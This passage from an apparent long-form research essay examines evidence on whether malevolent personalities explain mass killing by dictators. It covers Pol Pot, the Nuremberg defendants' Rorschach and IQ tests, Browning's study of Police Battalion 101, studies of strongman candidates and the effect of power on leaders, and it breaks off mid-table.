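The Independent, reviewing Chandler's biography, complained that no author had explained how such a gentle, popular teacher could have ended up as he did. The historian Gerard DeGroot reviewed Short's book under the title "The Smiling Psychopath", which treats the gentleness as a mask, but he warns against giving one man all the blame.

Althaus and Baumann, who worry most about malevolent people with good self-control, suggest that such people may deliberately display a personality quite unlike their own. This could explain Pol Pot's gentle manner. The idea is plausible, and Pol Pot knew how to hide. But someone who uses it to interpret a particular ruler can count cruelty as a sign of malevolence and kindness as a sign of concealment, so no behaviour would count against the diagnosis.

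The opposite explanation fits the pupils' memories equally well. A man with an ordinary temperament could have been sincerely kind to his pupils and later ordered killings because he believed the revolution required them. If nine out of ten secretly malevolent teachers would seem kind to their pupils, and nine out of ten sincere ones would too, then a pupil's fond memory does not change the odds between the two explanations.

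Pol Pot's gentle manner may not have revealed much about him. In Sopheap, a Khmer Rouge official who heard him speak at party meetings, compared his serenity to a monk's and called it a very Cambodian way of behaving. At most, his calm makes the kind of psychopathy that involves fights and outbursts unlikely.

Better evidence would show how Pol Pot felt about suffering. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* contrasts malevolent people, who enjoy inflicting suffering, with fanatics, who think the victims deserve it. A sadist might ask for details of the torture or come to watch, while a fanatic might want only the confession. Private recordings like Saddam's might settle which he was, but none are known. His absence from S-21 is weak evidence of fanaticism.

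While villagers starved under the foraging ban, Pol Pot and the other leaders ate well enough to look bloated in photographs. A strict believer would have put his beliefs before his comfort and shared the rations, but such privileges are common in dictatorships and do not require an unusually dark personality.

Pol Pot's colleague Son Sen was a former teacher whom Short describes as studious and personally strict. In the mid-1990s he had a group of market traders arrested as spies, and his men killed 52 people, including small children. If men as different as Son Sen and Pol Pot gave similar orders, the movement and its long war probably explain more of the brutality than either man's temperament does.

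Evidence from before the war would be the most valuable, but Chandler finds Pol Pot's years in the jungle after 1963 poorly documented. In 1962 the party's leader, Tou Samouth, disappeared, and Saloth Sar, as Pol Pot was then known, took his place. Sihanouk's police may well have killed Tou Samouth, but some writers have suspected Saloth Sar, without proof. If documents ever showed that Saloth Sar had betrayed him, they would be evidence that he had a comrade killed for his own advancement while he was still the teacher his pupils loved.

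## The Nuremberg defendants, the Nazi leaders who were tested in person

No psychologist is known to have given a personality test to Pol Pot or any of the other rulers discussed so far. The closest anyone came was in the prison at Nuremberg, where the Allies held the surviving leaders of Nazi Germany for trial in 1945 and 1946. Douglas Kelley, an American army psychiatrist, and Gustave Gilbert, an American psychologist, talked to the prisoners for months and gave them intelligence tests and the Rorschach test, in which people describe what they see in ten inkblots.

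The Allies had indicted 24 men. Robert Ley, the head of the Nazi labour organisation, hanged himself before the trial, the industrialist Gustav Krupp was too ill to attend, and Martin Bormann, Hitler's secretary, was missing. That left 21 in the dock.

### Tests in the cells

According to *The Nazi Mind* in The Paris Review, each man lived alone in a cell where the light was always on and a silent guard watched him through the door. Kelley visited every day, often for hours, and said he had never had patients so easy to interview. His official task was to help establish whether they were fit for trial. Nobody had asked for inkblot tests, and the court never used the results.

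Kelley had co-written a manual on the Rorschach test but spoke no German, while Gilbert spoke it fluently but had little experience with the test. According to Discover's *Rorschach Tests at the Nuremberg Trials*, the two men sat on the cell's cot with the prisoner squeezed between them. Kelley tested eight prisoners and Gilbert tested sixteen, including five Kelley had already tested.

Gilbert published the intelligence scores in his *Nuremberg Diary* in 1947. They come from a German version of the Wechsler-Bellevue, an American test on which the average is 100.

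| IQ | Defendants |
|---|---|
| 140 and above | Schacht 143, Seyss-Inquart 141 |
| 130–139 | Göring 138, Dönitz 138, Papen 134, Raeder 134, Frank 130, Fritzsche 130, Schirach 130 |
| 120–129 | Ribbentrop 129, Keitel 129, Speer 128, Jodl 127, Rosenberg 127, Neurath 125, Funk 124, Frick 124, Hess 120 |
| Below 120 | Sauckel 118, Kaltenbrunner 113, Streicher 106 |

The defendants' average IQ was 128, higher than about 97% of people would score. Julius Streicher, who published the viciously antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*, had the lowest score. In the research that Coolidge and colleagues summarise, high intelligence was the only striking similarity among the defendants. It doesn't explain much about their crimes, since ministers, admirals and central bankers would probably score well in any country.

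The answers to the inkblots had much less in common. In *Anatomy of Malice*, a 2013 lecture at the University of California, San Diego, Joel Dimsdale, a professor of psychiatry there, compared what five defendants saw in the second card, which is black and red. Hans Frank, who had ruled occupied Poland, saw his "darling bears" and a ballerina in a white dress. Albert Speer said it was a butterfly and refused to elaborate. Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, laughed and saw two dancing figures. Rudolf Hess, once Hitler's deputy, saw two men talking about a crime, with blood on their minds.

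Gilbert thought Göring's response to this card revealed his whole character. After the verdict, Göring asked him what the tests had shown. Gilbert replied that Göring had tried to flick the red spot away with a finger, as if wiping off blood, and was a moral coward. He also told him that "morbid neurotics" often say there is blood on that card. By that reasoning, a man was neurotic if he saw blood and a coward if he didn't. According to *Psychology at Nuremberg*, a Jewish Review of Books review of Dimsdale's later book on the defendants, Gilbert concluded from the Rorschach that Göring was of average intelligence. This conflicted with the intelligence test Gilbert himself had given him.

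### What Kelley and Gilbert concluded

Both men thought the defendants were sane. In 1946, before the verdicts, Kelley published a paper arguing that such personalities were not insane and could be found in any country. He described them as strong, dominant, aggressive and egocentric men who had been given the chance to seize power, and said that America had plenty like them "behind big desks deciding big affairs". He also had in mind American politicians such as Huey Long and the white supremacist Theodore Bilbo.

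Gilbert saw the defendants as a distinct type, ruthlessly aggressive and emotionally insensitive behind an amiable front. He called Göring an aggressive psychopath with an insatiable lust for power, titles and wealth. Dimsdale thinks Gilbert and Kelley also differed in their attitudes to the prisoners. Kelley found them intellectually interesting and got on well with Göring, who wept when Kelley left. Gilbert, who came from an Austrian Jewish family, loathed them.

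But *Oh Those Crazy Cards Again* (Brunner, 2001), a history of the dispute, finds that the two men and the other early participants disagreed surprisingly little about what the defendants were like, though they disagreed strongly about the labels "sane" and "psychopath". Kelley also thought Göring brutal and corrupt, and included a lack of conscience in his description of such men. A man like that is malevolent under the 2020 definition, whether his type is rare or common. Kelley's claim was closer to saying that ruthless people are everywhere than that the Nazis were ordinary, as he is often quoted. He could not have known how common ruthless people were, because he had not tested any American businessmen or politicians for comparison.

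Kelley saw signs of frontal lobe damage in Ley's answers to the inkblots. After Ley died, the army's pathologist, Webb Haymaker, examined his brain and found that the lobes had shrunk. This seemed to be a rare check on the inkblots, but Ley was an alcoholic with a stammer and a history of head injuries, so a doctor could have guessed at brain damage without the test. Haymaker also later decided that the damage was smaller than he had first thought.

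### Reading the records blind

Kelley and Gilbert fell out over who owned the material and threatened each other with legal action. In 1947 Molly Harrower, a leading expert on the Rorschach test, asked ten colleagues to analyse the records, and all of them found reasons to decline. She later explained that experts at the time had assumed a test could measure evil, and the records did not support this.

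Gilbert's records appeared in 1975 in a book by Florence Miale and Michael Selzer, who knew whose answers they were reading and described the defendants as a homogeneous group of warped psychopaths. Harrower doubted their analysis and set up a blind test. She sent ten experts coded records from the defendants, Unitarian ministers and psychiatric patients, and asked them to sort the records in whatever way made the most sense. The experts sorted them by how well each person seemed to function, which mixed the three groups together.

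Harrower then told the experts which records belonged together and gave them a list of groups to choose from. They mistook the Nazis for middle-class people, successful adults in the public eye or clergy, and the psychiatric patients for political assassins, people facing a death sentence or clergy.

This discredits Miale and Selzer, but it is weaker evidence that the Nazis were normal, because experts who mistake psychiatric patients for clergymen could easily miss a psychopath.

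Later researchers replaced expert impressions with standard scoring. In *Rorschach Records of Nazi War Criminals*, Zillmer, Archer and Castino (1989) used a modern system and computer software to re-score the answers of leaders sentenced to death or life imprisonment. They found varying degrees of disturbance and no single disorder common to the group. The Paris Review describes analyses in which Joachim von Ribbentrop, the foreign minister, appeared markedly disturbed and Frank appeared to be a cynical, antisocial madman. A speaker in a film by Facing History and Ourselves, an educational organisation, says that blind readings put everyone except Streicher well within the normal range, which seems too simple given the other findings.

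The best-adjusted defendant was Hjalmar Schacht, Hitler's former economics minister, whose test record suggested an "exceptionally well-integrated personality". But he is a poor example of a well-adjusted mass murderer, because he left the ministry in 1937 and was a concentration camp prisoner at the end of the war, and the court acquitted him.

The largest study, *The Quest for the Nazi Personality* (Zillmer, Harrower, Ritzler and colleagues, 1995), added nearly 200 records of less important people, mainly Danish collaborators and German occupation personnel in Denmark. Coolidge and colleagues report that the differences within this group again outweighed the similarities. The rank and file differed from the leaders in education, occupation and class but not in psychopathology. The sample was large enough to compare people who had taken part in brutality with people who had not. But Denmark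 was an unlikely place to find mass murderers, because the occupation there was relatively mild and most Danish Jews escaped to Sweden in 1943.

### Can inkblots detect a psychopath?

Lilienfeld (2005) notes that the original Rorschach test was severely criticized in the 1950s and 1960s, partly because it lacked standard procedures and average scores from the general population. Small differences in how an examiner gives the test can change the answers. At Nuremberg, some prisoners answered through an interpreter and some took the test twice, and re-scoring their records decades later could not correct for these differences.

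Even the modern version of the Rorschach test is poor at detecting psychopathy, the trait that matters most here. In 2010 the psychologist James Wood and colleagues pooled 22 studies with a total of 780 offenders and patients in forensic settings, all scored with the system that Zillmer and colleagues had used. The average correlation between Rorschach scores and psychopathy was about .06, close to zero. Finding no common psychopathy in the Nuremberg defendants' responses is therefore roughly what one would expect whether or not the men were psychopaths.

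The setting also distorted the results. According to Jewish Currents, Dimsdale doubted that anyone could tell which answers were abnormal for a former minister in a cell who might soon be hanged. Depression in Streicher's record might reflect his personality or the prospect of execution. Few of the defendants had killed anyone with their own hands, and in the lecture Dimsdale also asked whether they were the right Nazis to test.

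Dimsdale's reassessment concentrates on Ley, Streicher, Hess and Göring, whose malice he thinks had different roots. Ley was brain-damaged and impulsive, Streicher was obsessed with Jews, and Hess was so suspicious that he saved samples of his food as proof of poisoning. Göring was charming, cynical and sane. Dimsdale concludes that Kelley was right that there is darkness in everyone, and that Gilbert was right that some people have something darker in them. This is a reasonable reading of 21 very different men, because a few of them could have been psychopaths even if there was no common Nazi personality.

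The interviews are better evidence than the inkblot tests. Göring told another prison psychiatrist, Leon Goldensohn, that he would not have been too bothered by the killing of Jews if he had really thought it would win the war, though he considered it unsportsmanlike to kill children. He said this even though he was on trial for his life and had good reason to sound more humane than he was.

According to *Clinical/Abnormal Perspectives*, a review of the psychological literature, psychologists have largely abandoned the idea that psychopathology played a significant role in Nazism or the Holocaust. The tests of the Nazi leaders don't support so strong a conclusion about them. The evidence against a significant role for psychopathology is much stronger for the men who did the killing, and it comes from their behavior rather than from inkblot tests.

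### The policemen at Józefów

In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the American historian Christopher Browning studied Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of about 500 men from Hamburg. Their average age was 39, and most were working-class and too old for the army. About a quarter of the rank and file belonged to the Nazi Party. Nobody had picked them for brutality. Browning drew on interrogations of 210 of the men that West German prosecutors conducted in the 1960s.

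On 13 July 1942, outside the Polish village of Józefów, Major Wilhelm Trapp told his men in Reserve Police Battalion 101 that they had to shoot the village's Jewish women, children and old people. He was in tears, and he then offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward.

More men dropped out once the shooting began. Some asked their sergeants for other work, and some hid or deliberately missed. Browning estimates that between 10% and 20% of those assigned to the firing squads got out of it, so at least 80% kept shooting until they had killed about 1,500 people. By the end of 1943 the battalion had shot at least 38,000 Jews and put 45,000 more on trains to the Treblinka death camp.

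Refusing carried little risk. One lieutenant refused from the start to take part, and Trapp gave him other duties and later let him return to Hamburg. Browning notes that no defendant in the postwar trials documented a case of severe punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. He thinks most of the men shot because their comrades were shooting, and refusing meant looking weak and leaving the killing to others.

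Solomon Asch's work on conformity fits such behaviour better than Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale, which many people use to explain it. *The Quest for the Nazi Personality* describes how most of Asch's subjects agreed with a group of strangers about the length of a line when they could see that the group was wrong. In Milgram's experiments, a majority of volunteers obeyed an experimenter and gave what they believed were 450-volt shocks to a man in the next room. But Trapp was weeping and had offered the men a way out, so he was hardly an overbearing authority.

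Psychopaths cannot account for Józefów either. Even at about 4.5%, the higher of the rates researchers have estimated for adults, a battalion of 500 would include only about 23. Men without a taste for cruelty also shot people, though individual temperament did affect how cruel the killing was. At Łomazy that August, Lieutenant Hartwig Gnade picked out elderly bearded Jews, made them crawl and had them beaten before they were shot.

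### Goldhagen's reply

Daniel Goldhagen used the same interrogations in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) but argued that the policemen killed Jews because they thought it was right. In his view, centuries of German antisemitism had prepared them to want Jews gone. He pointed to the cruelty that nobody had ordered, the photographs the men took as souvenirs and the small number who accepted Trapp's offer. He also discounted testimony in which the men excused themselves, because defendants lie and because German law treats race hatred as a base motive that can turn a killing into murder.

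Goldhagen is right that the men had a strong reason not to mention antisemitism in the 1960s. But discarding every excuse they gave leaves mostly evidence that supports his view. Browning replied that German units also massacred Poles and Soviet prisoners, who had not been the targets of centuries of antisemitism. The battalion included 14 men from Luxembourg, who had not grown up in Germany. Browning found no sign that they behaved very differently, though the evidence about them is thin.

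The sociologist Michael Mann partly corrects Browning. The Wilson Quarterly's *'Ordinary' Mass Murderers?* reports that he examined the backgrounds of 1,581 presumed German war criminals and found that they clustered towards the "real Nazi" end of the spectrum. He accepts that fairly ordinary people must also have taken part, because there were so many perpetrators. His sample probably exaggerates the share of committed Nazis, since investigators were more likely to pursue the prominent and the zealous. Still, it suggests that conviction mattered more among the organisers of the murder than it did among Browning's reservists.

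Browning and Goldhagen disagree about whether the men conformed or believed, but neither explanation requires an unusual personality.

### What a ruler needs from other people

*The Quest for the Nazi Personality* gives an estimate of 150,000 to 200,000 Germans actively responsible for war crimes. Without AI to do their work, a ruler depends on people like them, and on many more who run the trains and keep the records. That dependence was a weak safeguard at Józefów, where a dozen policemen refused to take part but enough others were willing to carry out the massacre. For some later massacres, the SS also supplied auxiliaries, many of them recruited from Soviet prisoners of war, which spared the policemen some of the shooting.

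If most people will go along with their comrades, the character of whoever gives the orders matters more. The Hamburg policemen had not been killing Jews on their own initiative before 1942, and under a different government most of them would probably have kept doing ordinary police work. Goldhagen's account gives the ruler a smaller role because it supposes that millions of Germans were ready to kill Jews, but someone still had to order the killing.

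None of this shows what Hitler himself was like. He chose many of the defendants because they were useful and obedient, and one of the few traits they shared on the inkblot test was a chameleon-like readiness to adapt to orders. Hitler refused to serve under anyone in 1932, though doing so would have brought him a share of power sooner. Even a perfect test of his subordinates would show only what kind of people he could work with, and they need not have resembled him.

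## Whether malevolent people reach power more often than others

The cases of Hitler, Stalin, Mao, Saddam Hussein and Pol Pot would not show that people with strong dark traits reach power more often than others, even if all five men had such traits. Biographers and psychologists chose them because so many people died under their rule, which leaves out malevolent rulers who never killed on that scale and malevolent people who never reached power.

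### Five killers out of six

Suppose that 20 of every 100 rulers have markedly raised levels of dark traits, and that five of those 20 and one of the other 80 commit mass killing.

| | Commit mass killing | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised dark traits | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| No raised dark traits | 1 | 79 | 80 |

In this example, 15 of the 20 malevolent rulers did not commit mass killing. Someone who studies only the six killers won't see those 15, and may conclude that malevolent rulers are mass killers because five of the six had the traits. The traits still matter a great deal, since a ruler who has them is 20 times as likely to commit mass killing as one who doesn't (25% against 1.25%).

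The table does not show whether the traits help people reach power, because it leaves out everyone who never became a ruler. If 20% of the people who sought power had the traits, the same share as among the rulers, then people with the traits were no more likely to succeed than others. If only 2% of adults have them, rulers have them ten times as often as the public, but perhaps only because malevolent people seek power more often. A researcher would need to know how common the traits are among the public, contenders and winners, and nobody has all three figures for dictators.

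Historians' hindsight could also produce the five in six. Suppose the traits have nothing to do with mass killing. Twenty of the 100 rulers have them and six rulers commit mass killing, but only one of the six has the traits, about what chance would produce. The other 19 malevolent rulers are among the 94 who do not commit mass killing. Historians now rate all 100, knowing what each of them did. They correctly identify the malevolent killer, but they also see cruelty in the lives of four of the other five killers because they interpret every anecdote in light of the deaths, so they rate five of the six as malevolent. They excuse four of the 19 malevolent rulers who did not commit mass killing as merely vain or tough.

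The ratings then show raised traits in five of the six killers and 15 of the 94 others, as in the table. Althaus and Baumann suspect historians of both mistakes. Asking more historians would not help, because they all know what happened. Giving raters early letters and reports with the names removed would help, much as Molly Harrower hid the names on the Nuremberg inkblot records, but few such documents exist for most dictators.

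### Strongmen and other candidates

Living politicians are easier to compare because researchers can include the harmless ones. Nai and Toros (2020), in *The peculiar personality of strongmen*, studied 157 candidates in 81 elections held between June 2016 and July 2019. In the week after each election, they wrote to scholars of that country's politics, and more than 1,800 replied, about six for each candidate. The scholars rated each candidate from 0 to 4 on two statements per trait, for example that the candidate tends to be callous or insensitive.

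Nai and Toros separately picked out 14 candidates whom observers commonly describe as autocratic, including Vladimir Putin, Donald Trump, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Jair Bolsonaro, Rodrigo Duterte, Narendra Modi and Benjamin Netanyahu. These were the average ratings:

| | 14 strongmen | 143 other candidates | 59 of the others, on the political right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 3.05 | 2.15 | 2.55 |
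| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.77 | 2.99 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.83 | 2.18 | 2.45 |

The usual way to express such a gap is in standard deviations, written d. Nai and Toros report d = 0.67 for psychopathy, 0.58 for narcissism and 0.51 for Machiavellianism, but their formula is for two groups of equal size. For groups of 14 and 143 the right formula is

d = t × √(1/14 + 1/143)

where t is the test statistic they report. This gives about 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9, so the gaps are larger than the article suggests. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average strongman scored higher on psychopathy than nearly nine in ten of the other candidates.

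The meaning of the gaps is less clear. All 14 strongmen are on the right, and the scholars who rated them leaned somewhat to the left. When the strongmen are compared only with other right-wing candidates, the gap in psychopathy falls from 0.90 to 0.50 points, and the gap in Machiavellianism is no longer statistically secure. The scholars did not know which candidates Nai and Toros would call autocratic, but they had read the same news. A politician who threatens opponents is likely both to be classed as a strongman and to score high for callousness.

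The study also cannot show that dark traits helped these men to win. Nai and Toros included only strongmen who had gained national office, so they left out Marine Le Pen in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands. Putin had been in power for most of two decades when the scholars rated him, so his scores may partly reflect the effect of holding power. High narcissism was also not unique to the strongmen. Across all 157 candidates, narcissism had the highest average score of the eight traits, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, scored above 3.5, as Putin did.

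Nai and Toros had no matching ratings of ordinary citizens. They do mention a Danish study in which politicians scored higher than voters on honesty-humility, a trait whose low end closely resembles what the dark traits have in common. If malevolent people reached power more often than others, politicians should have scored lower. But the politicians rated themselves, and politicians are practised at presenting themselves as honest.

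Smith, Hachen and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of research literature*, found 40 studies published since 2002 on dark traits in real politicians. This is less evidence than it sounds, because 32 relied at least partly on other people's ratings, half covered only the United States, nearly half reported on Trump, and 15 drew on the same two sets of expert ratings, one of which Nai and Toros also used.

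Of the studies in the review, a 2004 one by Mark Haviland and colleagues comes closest to comparing good rulers with bad ones. They measured how well existing personality descriptions of 42 national leaders matched experts' picture of a psychopath. As expected, the 13 controversial leaders matched it more closely on average (0.21) than the 29 respected ones (−0.14), but a leader's reputation would influence both the personality description and the choice of group.

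Coolidge and colleagues proposed checking their results for Hitler by having his admirers fill in the questionnaire, and another study did something similar for Trump. After the 2016 election, 219 American voters rated him on a short form of Coolidge's inventory. Hillary Clinton's voters put him in the 99th percentile for both sadistic and narcissistic personality. His own voters put him in the 98th for sadistic and the 94th for narcissistic, so dislike alone does not explain the high scores. But their sadism score is almost as extreme as the one historians gave Hitler, so the questionnaire poorly distinguishes a combative elected politician from the perpetrator of a genocide.

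### Who wants to run

Malevolent people may be common among rulers because they are keener to rule. Peterson and Palmer (2021), in *The Dark is Rising*, surveyed 804 Americans who had signed up online to answer questions for money. After adjusting for age, income, gender and other differences, people at the top of the dark triad scale were about 60 percentage points more likely than people at the bottom to have thought many times about running for office, and about 40 points more likely to feel qualified. Scores on a matching scale of kindly traits, such as faith in humanity, made no difference to whether people had thought many times about running, and about 10 points' difference to whether they felt qualified.

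These effects are suspiciously large. The three dark traits correlated with one another at 0.81 to 0.89, so respondents hardly distinguished between them. People high in Machiavellianism also reported doing more for charity, which is odd for a trait defined by exploiting others. Some respondents may have given high answers to everything, which would make dark traits and ambition rise together even if they are unrelated. An earlier survey, *The Dark Triad and nascent political ambition* (Peterson and Palmer, 2019), found that people high in Machiavellianism were also more likely to enjoy the chores of campaigning.

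*Do we only have narcissists to choose from?* (Sendinc and Hatemi, 2023) used a nationally representative American survey to study people who had run for office, not just considered it. The survey measured narcissism by asking people whether they were narcissists. According to Smith and colleagues, the most narcissistic respondents were about five times as likely to have run as the least narcissistic. However, only 29 of the 818 people in the analysis had ever run, so a few different answers could change the ratio considerably. The survey also covered running for office rather than winning.

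Together, the surveys make it likely that vain people put themselves forward more often. There is much less evidence that callous people do, though their traits matter most for mass killing.

### Who gets promoted

There is much more research on leaders in ordinary organisations. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019), a meta-analysis, pooled 92 samples from earlier studies, many of them from business. People with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective once they had. The link with becoming a leader held for men but was largely absent for women. According to Iowa State University (2018), Credé said there was no evidence that psychopaths fill every executive suite.

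Even the weak link depends on how researchers define a leader. According to *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad, Big Five, and Leadership Intention*, Landay and colleagues found the link when they counted the leadership posts people had held, but not when they measured how much peers saw them as leaders. In a summary for SPSP, a society of psychologists, Landay and Harms suggest that the useful trait is boldness, which attracts followers and helps a person make decisions when others are afraid.

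*Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life* reports a survey of 3,387 people in which the number of leadership posts they had held correlated at 0.13 with their total psychopathy score. The correlation was 0.15 for fearless dominance (a mixture of boldness and social confidence), 0.09 for impulsive self-centredness and 0.05 for coldheartedness. Coldheartedness, the part of psychopathy that would make a ruler indifferent to a famine, was therefore almost unrelated to how many leadership posts people had held.

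Narcissism shows a similar pattern. Grijalva, Harms and colleagues (2014), in *Narcissism and Leadership*, pooled earlier studies and found that narcissists were more likely to become leaders but no better at leading. Narcissists tend to be outgoing, and this extraversion explained why they were more likely to become leaders.

Even a small correlation can matter at the very top, because so few people get there. Suppose that psychopathy and worldly success both follow bell curves, and that a correlation of 0.13 holds all the way up. Among the most successful one in a million people, about 8.6% would then score as high on psychopathy as the top 2.3% of the population. Malevolent people, defined by that score, would be nearly four times as common in this group as in the population, but more than nine in ten of its members would not be malevolent. Whether the correlation holds that far up is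 unknown, since hardly anyone in these samples ran anything larger than a company.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on some popular statistics. *Dark Personalities in Power* (Carson, 2022), a master's thesis at Leiden University, repeats estimates that 16% to 21% of business leaders are psychopaths, compared with about 1% of the public. If those leaders are roughly the top one person in a thousand, even the lower estimate would require a correlation of about 0.4, three times the one in the survey.

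### How far candidates can stand in for dictators

Nai and Toros left out countries without competitive elections, so their results concern only one route to dictatorship, and perhaps not the most common. Hitler would have fitted their sample in 1932, when he was winning more votes than any other party leader. Stalin, Mao, Saddam and Pol Pot would not have, because they rose inside armed or underground parties, where voters had no say and rivals could be exiled or killed.

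They also did not measure sadism, and the upper limit of their scale is too low for comparisons with the worst rulers. Two statements about callousness can be used to distinguish a rude politician from a gentle one, but a candidate who insults opponents and a ruler who signs lists of people to be shot could both get the top score of 4.

Candidates in democracies also face courts, newspapers and the next election, which limit what even a very callous person can do. A candidate who has never killed anybody may not want to, or may only lack the opportunity. Studies of candidates are therefore poor evidence about what malevolent people do with unlimited power, but better evidence about who gets ahead in an open contest. In such contests, narcissism seems to give an advantage, while the advantage from other dark traits seems small or uncertain. The advantage of dark traits might well be larger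 where nobody punishes lying and murder, but no one has measured it there.

### Glad's explanation of why tyrants overreach

The political psychologist Betty Glad began with a different question, why tyrants so often ruin themselves after winning power. In *Why Tyrants Go Too Far* (2002), she argued that one kind of personality explains both their rise and their downfall. She described tyrants as narcissists with severe deficiencies of the superego, the psychoanalytic term for conscience.

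Narcissistic traits can help a person rise to power. Rosenthal's literature review *Narcissism and Leadership* quotes Glad on the narcissist's skill in "deception, manipulation, and intimidation". The narcissist also has grandiose fantasies, but at this stage rivals and superiors are still strong enough to keep them in check.

Winning power removes that resistance. In Glad's account, the ruler then becomes worse at telling fantasy from fact and begins to act on his fantasies. He commits cruelties that serve no political purpose, overreaches in foreign wars and offends people whose support he needs. He also makes new enemies, whose hostility confirms his suspicions and makes him more paranoid and erratic. Glad contrasts him with the ruler Machiavelli describes, who uses cruelty to secure power and then moderates it.

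Saddam's career fits this well. He was patient and calculating in 1968, when he still needed allies, but in 1990 he invaded Kuwait and provoked a war with a US-led coalition. Francisco Franco fits Glad's other type. His regime executed tens of thousands of opponents during and after the Spanish Civil War, but he resisted Hitler's pressure to join the Second World War and died in office in 1975.

Stalin, another of Glad's examples, killed far more of his own officials than his security can have required, and he nearly lost everything by purging the army and misjudging Hitler in 1941. But it is difficult to say that he was ruined, because he ruled for a quarter of a century and died in power with an empire larger than the one he had taken over.

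Glad's explanation also competes with a simpler one, that any ruler whom nobody dares to contradict will get bad information and make bad decisions, whatever his personality. After Mao punished Peng Dehuai, officials hid the famine from Mao. His personality may have determined whether he punished Peng, but officials' fear was enough to cause the misinformation that followed.

American presidents offer a mild test of the idea that one trait both helps and harms a leader. Smith and colleagues describe two studies that used experts' ratings of 42 presidents. In one, grandiose narcissism was associated with winning the popular vote and persuading the public, but also with unethical conduct and a greater chance of impeachment, as Glad's account would predict. In the other, on psychopathy, fearless dominance was associated with persuasiveness and good handling of crises. A separate component, impulsive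 antisociality, was associated with impeachment resolutions and had almost no benefits. In psychopathy, then, the qualities that help a leader seem to differ from those that do harm, though some people have both.

### Party struggles, inheritance and elections

Carson argues that people with dark traits do best where leadership brings large rewards, the rules are vague and nobody punishes deceit or violence. This is plausible, but Carson tests it only on Stalin, whose success cannot show how he would have fared under stricter rules.

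A struggle inside a ruthless party can act as a filter because it has many rounds. Suppose that one contender in ten is malevolent, so that the odds are 1 to 9, and that malevolent contenders are a times as likely as others to survive each round. After k rounds the odds are

aᵏ to 9

If 10% of contenders are malevolent at the start and they are twice as likely as the others to survive each round, they make up 47% of the survivors after three rounds and 78% after five. If they are only 1.2 times as likely to survive, they make up 16% after three rounds. The result depends heavily on the size of the advantage, which is not known from the historical record.

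Malevolence may not help at every stage of the rise to power. Ezhov and Beria were as ruthless as anyone in the Soviet leadership, and their colleagues had both of them shot, partly out of fear. Stalin defeated his rivals in the 1920s more through patience and deceit than violence, and had them killed only after he had won. Brutality mattered more during the civil war, when the party was fighting to survive and had little use for anyone unwilling to shoot people.

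Inheritance should select for malevolence less than any other route to power, since an heir need not defeat anybody. Bashar al-Assad was training as an eye doctor in London when his elder brother, their father's chosen successor as ruler of Syria, died in a car crash in 1994. Assad became president in 2000. After an uprising in 2011, his forces killed well over 100,000 civilians, many of them with bombs and others in prison. Since he had not won power in a contest that favored cruelty, either he had malevolent traits by chance or upbringing, or a ruler without them can order mass killing when his family's regime is at stake. Some heirs do have to compete, as Kim Jong-il did when he edged out an uncle and a half-brother before his father chose him.

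Comparing hereditary rulers with rulers who fought their way up could help to show whether contests for power favour malevolent people. If they do, the hereditary rulers should be less malevolent on average, and the gap would measure the effect of the contest. Nobody seems to have rated the two groups in a way that avoids the problem of hindsight.

Elections expose candidates to more scrutiny, but they do not reliably screen out dark traits. Smith and colleagues describe a study of international candidates in which each extra point of psychopathy on the experts' scale was associated with a vote share about 6% higher. But among 445 Americans surveyed around the 2020 election, people who saw more dark traits in Trump or Joe Biden were more likely to reject that candidate. Both findings can be true, because voters may not see the traits that experts see, or may not mind them in a candidate on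 their own side. In another study, voters with populist attitudes liked candidates more when experts had rated those candidates high on dark traits.

Elections are useful as a filter mainly because they are repeated. Voters can later remove a leader they misjudged, whereas the winner of a party struggle stays in place, but this safeguard fails if the leader abolishes elections first. Hitler secured the power to make laws without parliament less than two months after becoming chancellor.

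### Whether power makes people worse

All of this assumes that rulers had their traits before they ruled, but they may have acquired them in office. Samuel Bendahan, Christian Zehnder and colleagues tested a small version of this idea in *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015). Volunteers played games for real money in which leaders could choose a division that was good for the group or one that paid the leader more and shrank the total. The researchers varied the number of followers and how freely the leader could choose.

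In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders with more followers took more at the group's expense, and so did leaders with more freedom to choose. The second, with 240 participants, tracked leaders over repeated decisions and measured their personality and hormones. Honest leaders behaved better at first, but power worsened their decisions too. Corruption was highest among leaders who had both a lot of power and high testosterone.

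Unlike a comparison of real rulers with ordinary citizens, this design avoids the selection problem, because the experimenters gave people power instead of studying those who had sought it. The result is also compatible with both views, since personality affected how leaders behaved at first and power affected how their behavior changed.

Taking a larger share of a small pot is very different from ordering executions. The leaders had no rivals to fear and no flatterers, and they had not spent years in office. A laboratory session is also too short to change anyone's personality, so leaders with more freedom may have had more chances to act on greed they already had. The link with testosterone is the least certain result because it rests on a single sample of modest size.

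For real dictators, the best evidence is the order of events. Stalin at Tsaritsyn, Mao in Jiangxi and Saddam after the 1968 coup were all ruthless long before they ruled a country, which is evidence against the idea that supreme power made them ruthless. But each already commanded armed men, and the experiments suggest that even a little power can change how people behave. There is little evidence of how dictators behaved before they had any power. Sverdlov found Stalin a selfish roommate, Kubizek found Hitler overbearing, and Pol Pot's pupils found him kind.

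## How much of the killing was due to the ruler, the ideology or the circumstances

The malevolence argument combines several questions, and the five rulers differ a good deal on them. The evidence for these answers varies greatly in quality, and the last column is mostly informed guesswork.

| | Did he have the traits? | Before he took power? | Did they help him rise? | Did they enlarge the killing? | Would another ruler have done the same? |
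|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitler | Callous, vengeful, grandiose; sadism unproven | Overbearing from youth, callous by 1932 | Yes, when he refused any post but chancellor | Yes, decisively | Very unlikely under Papen or Schleicher |
| Stalin | Callous, deceitful, spiteful; evidence of sadism second-hand | Yes, at Tsaritsyn in 1918 | Yes, through patience and betrayal | Yes, he raised the quotas for shooting | Some repression, but hardly on that scale |
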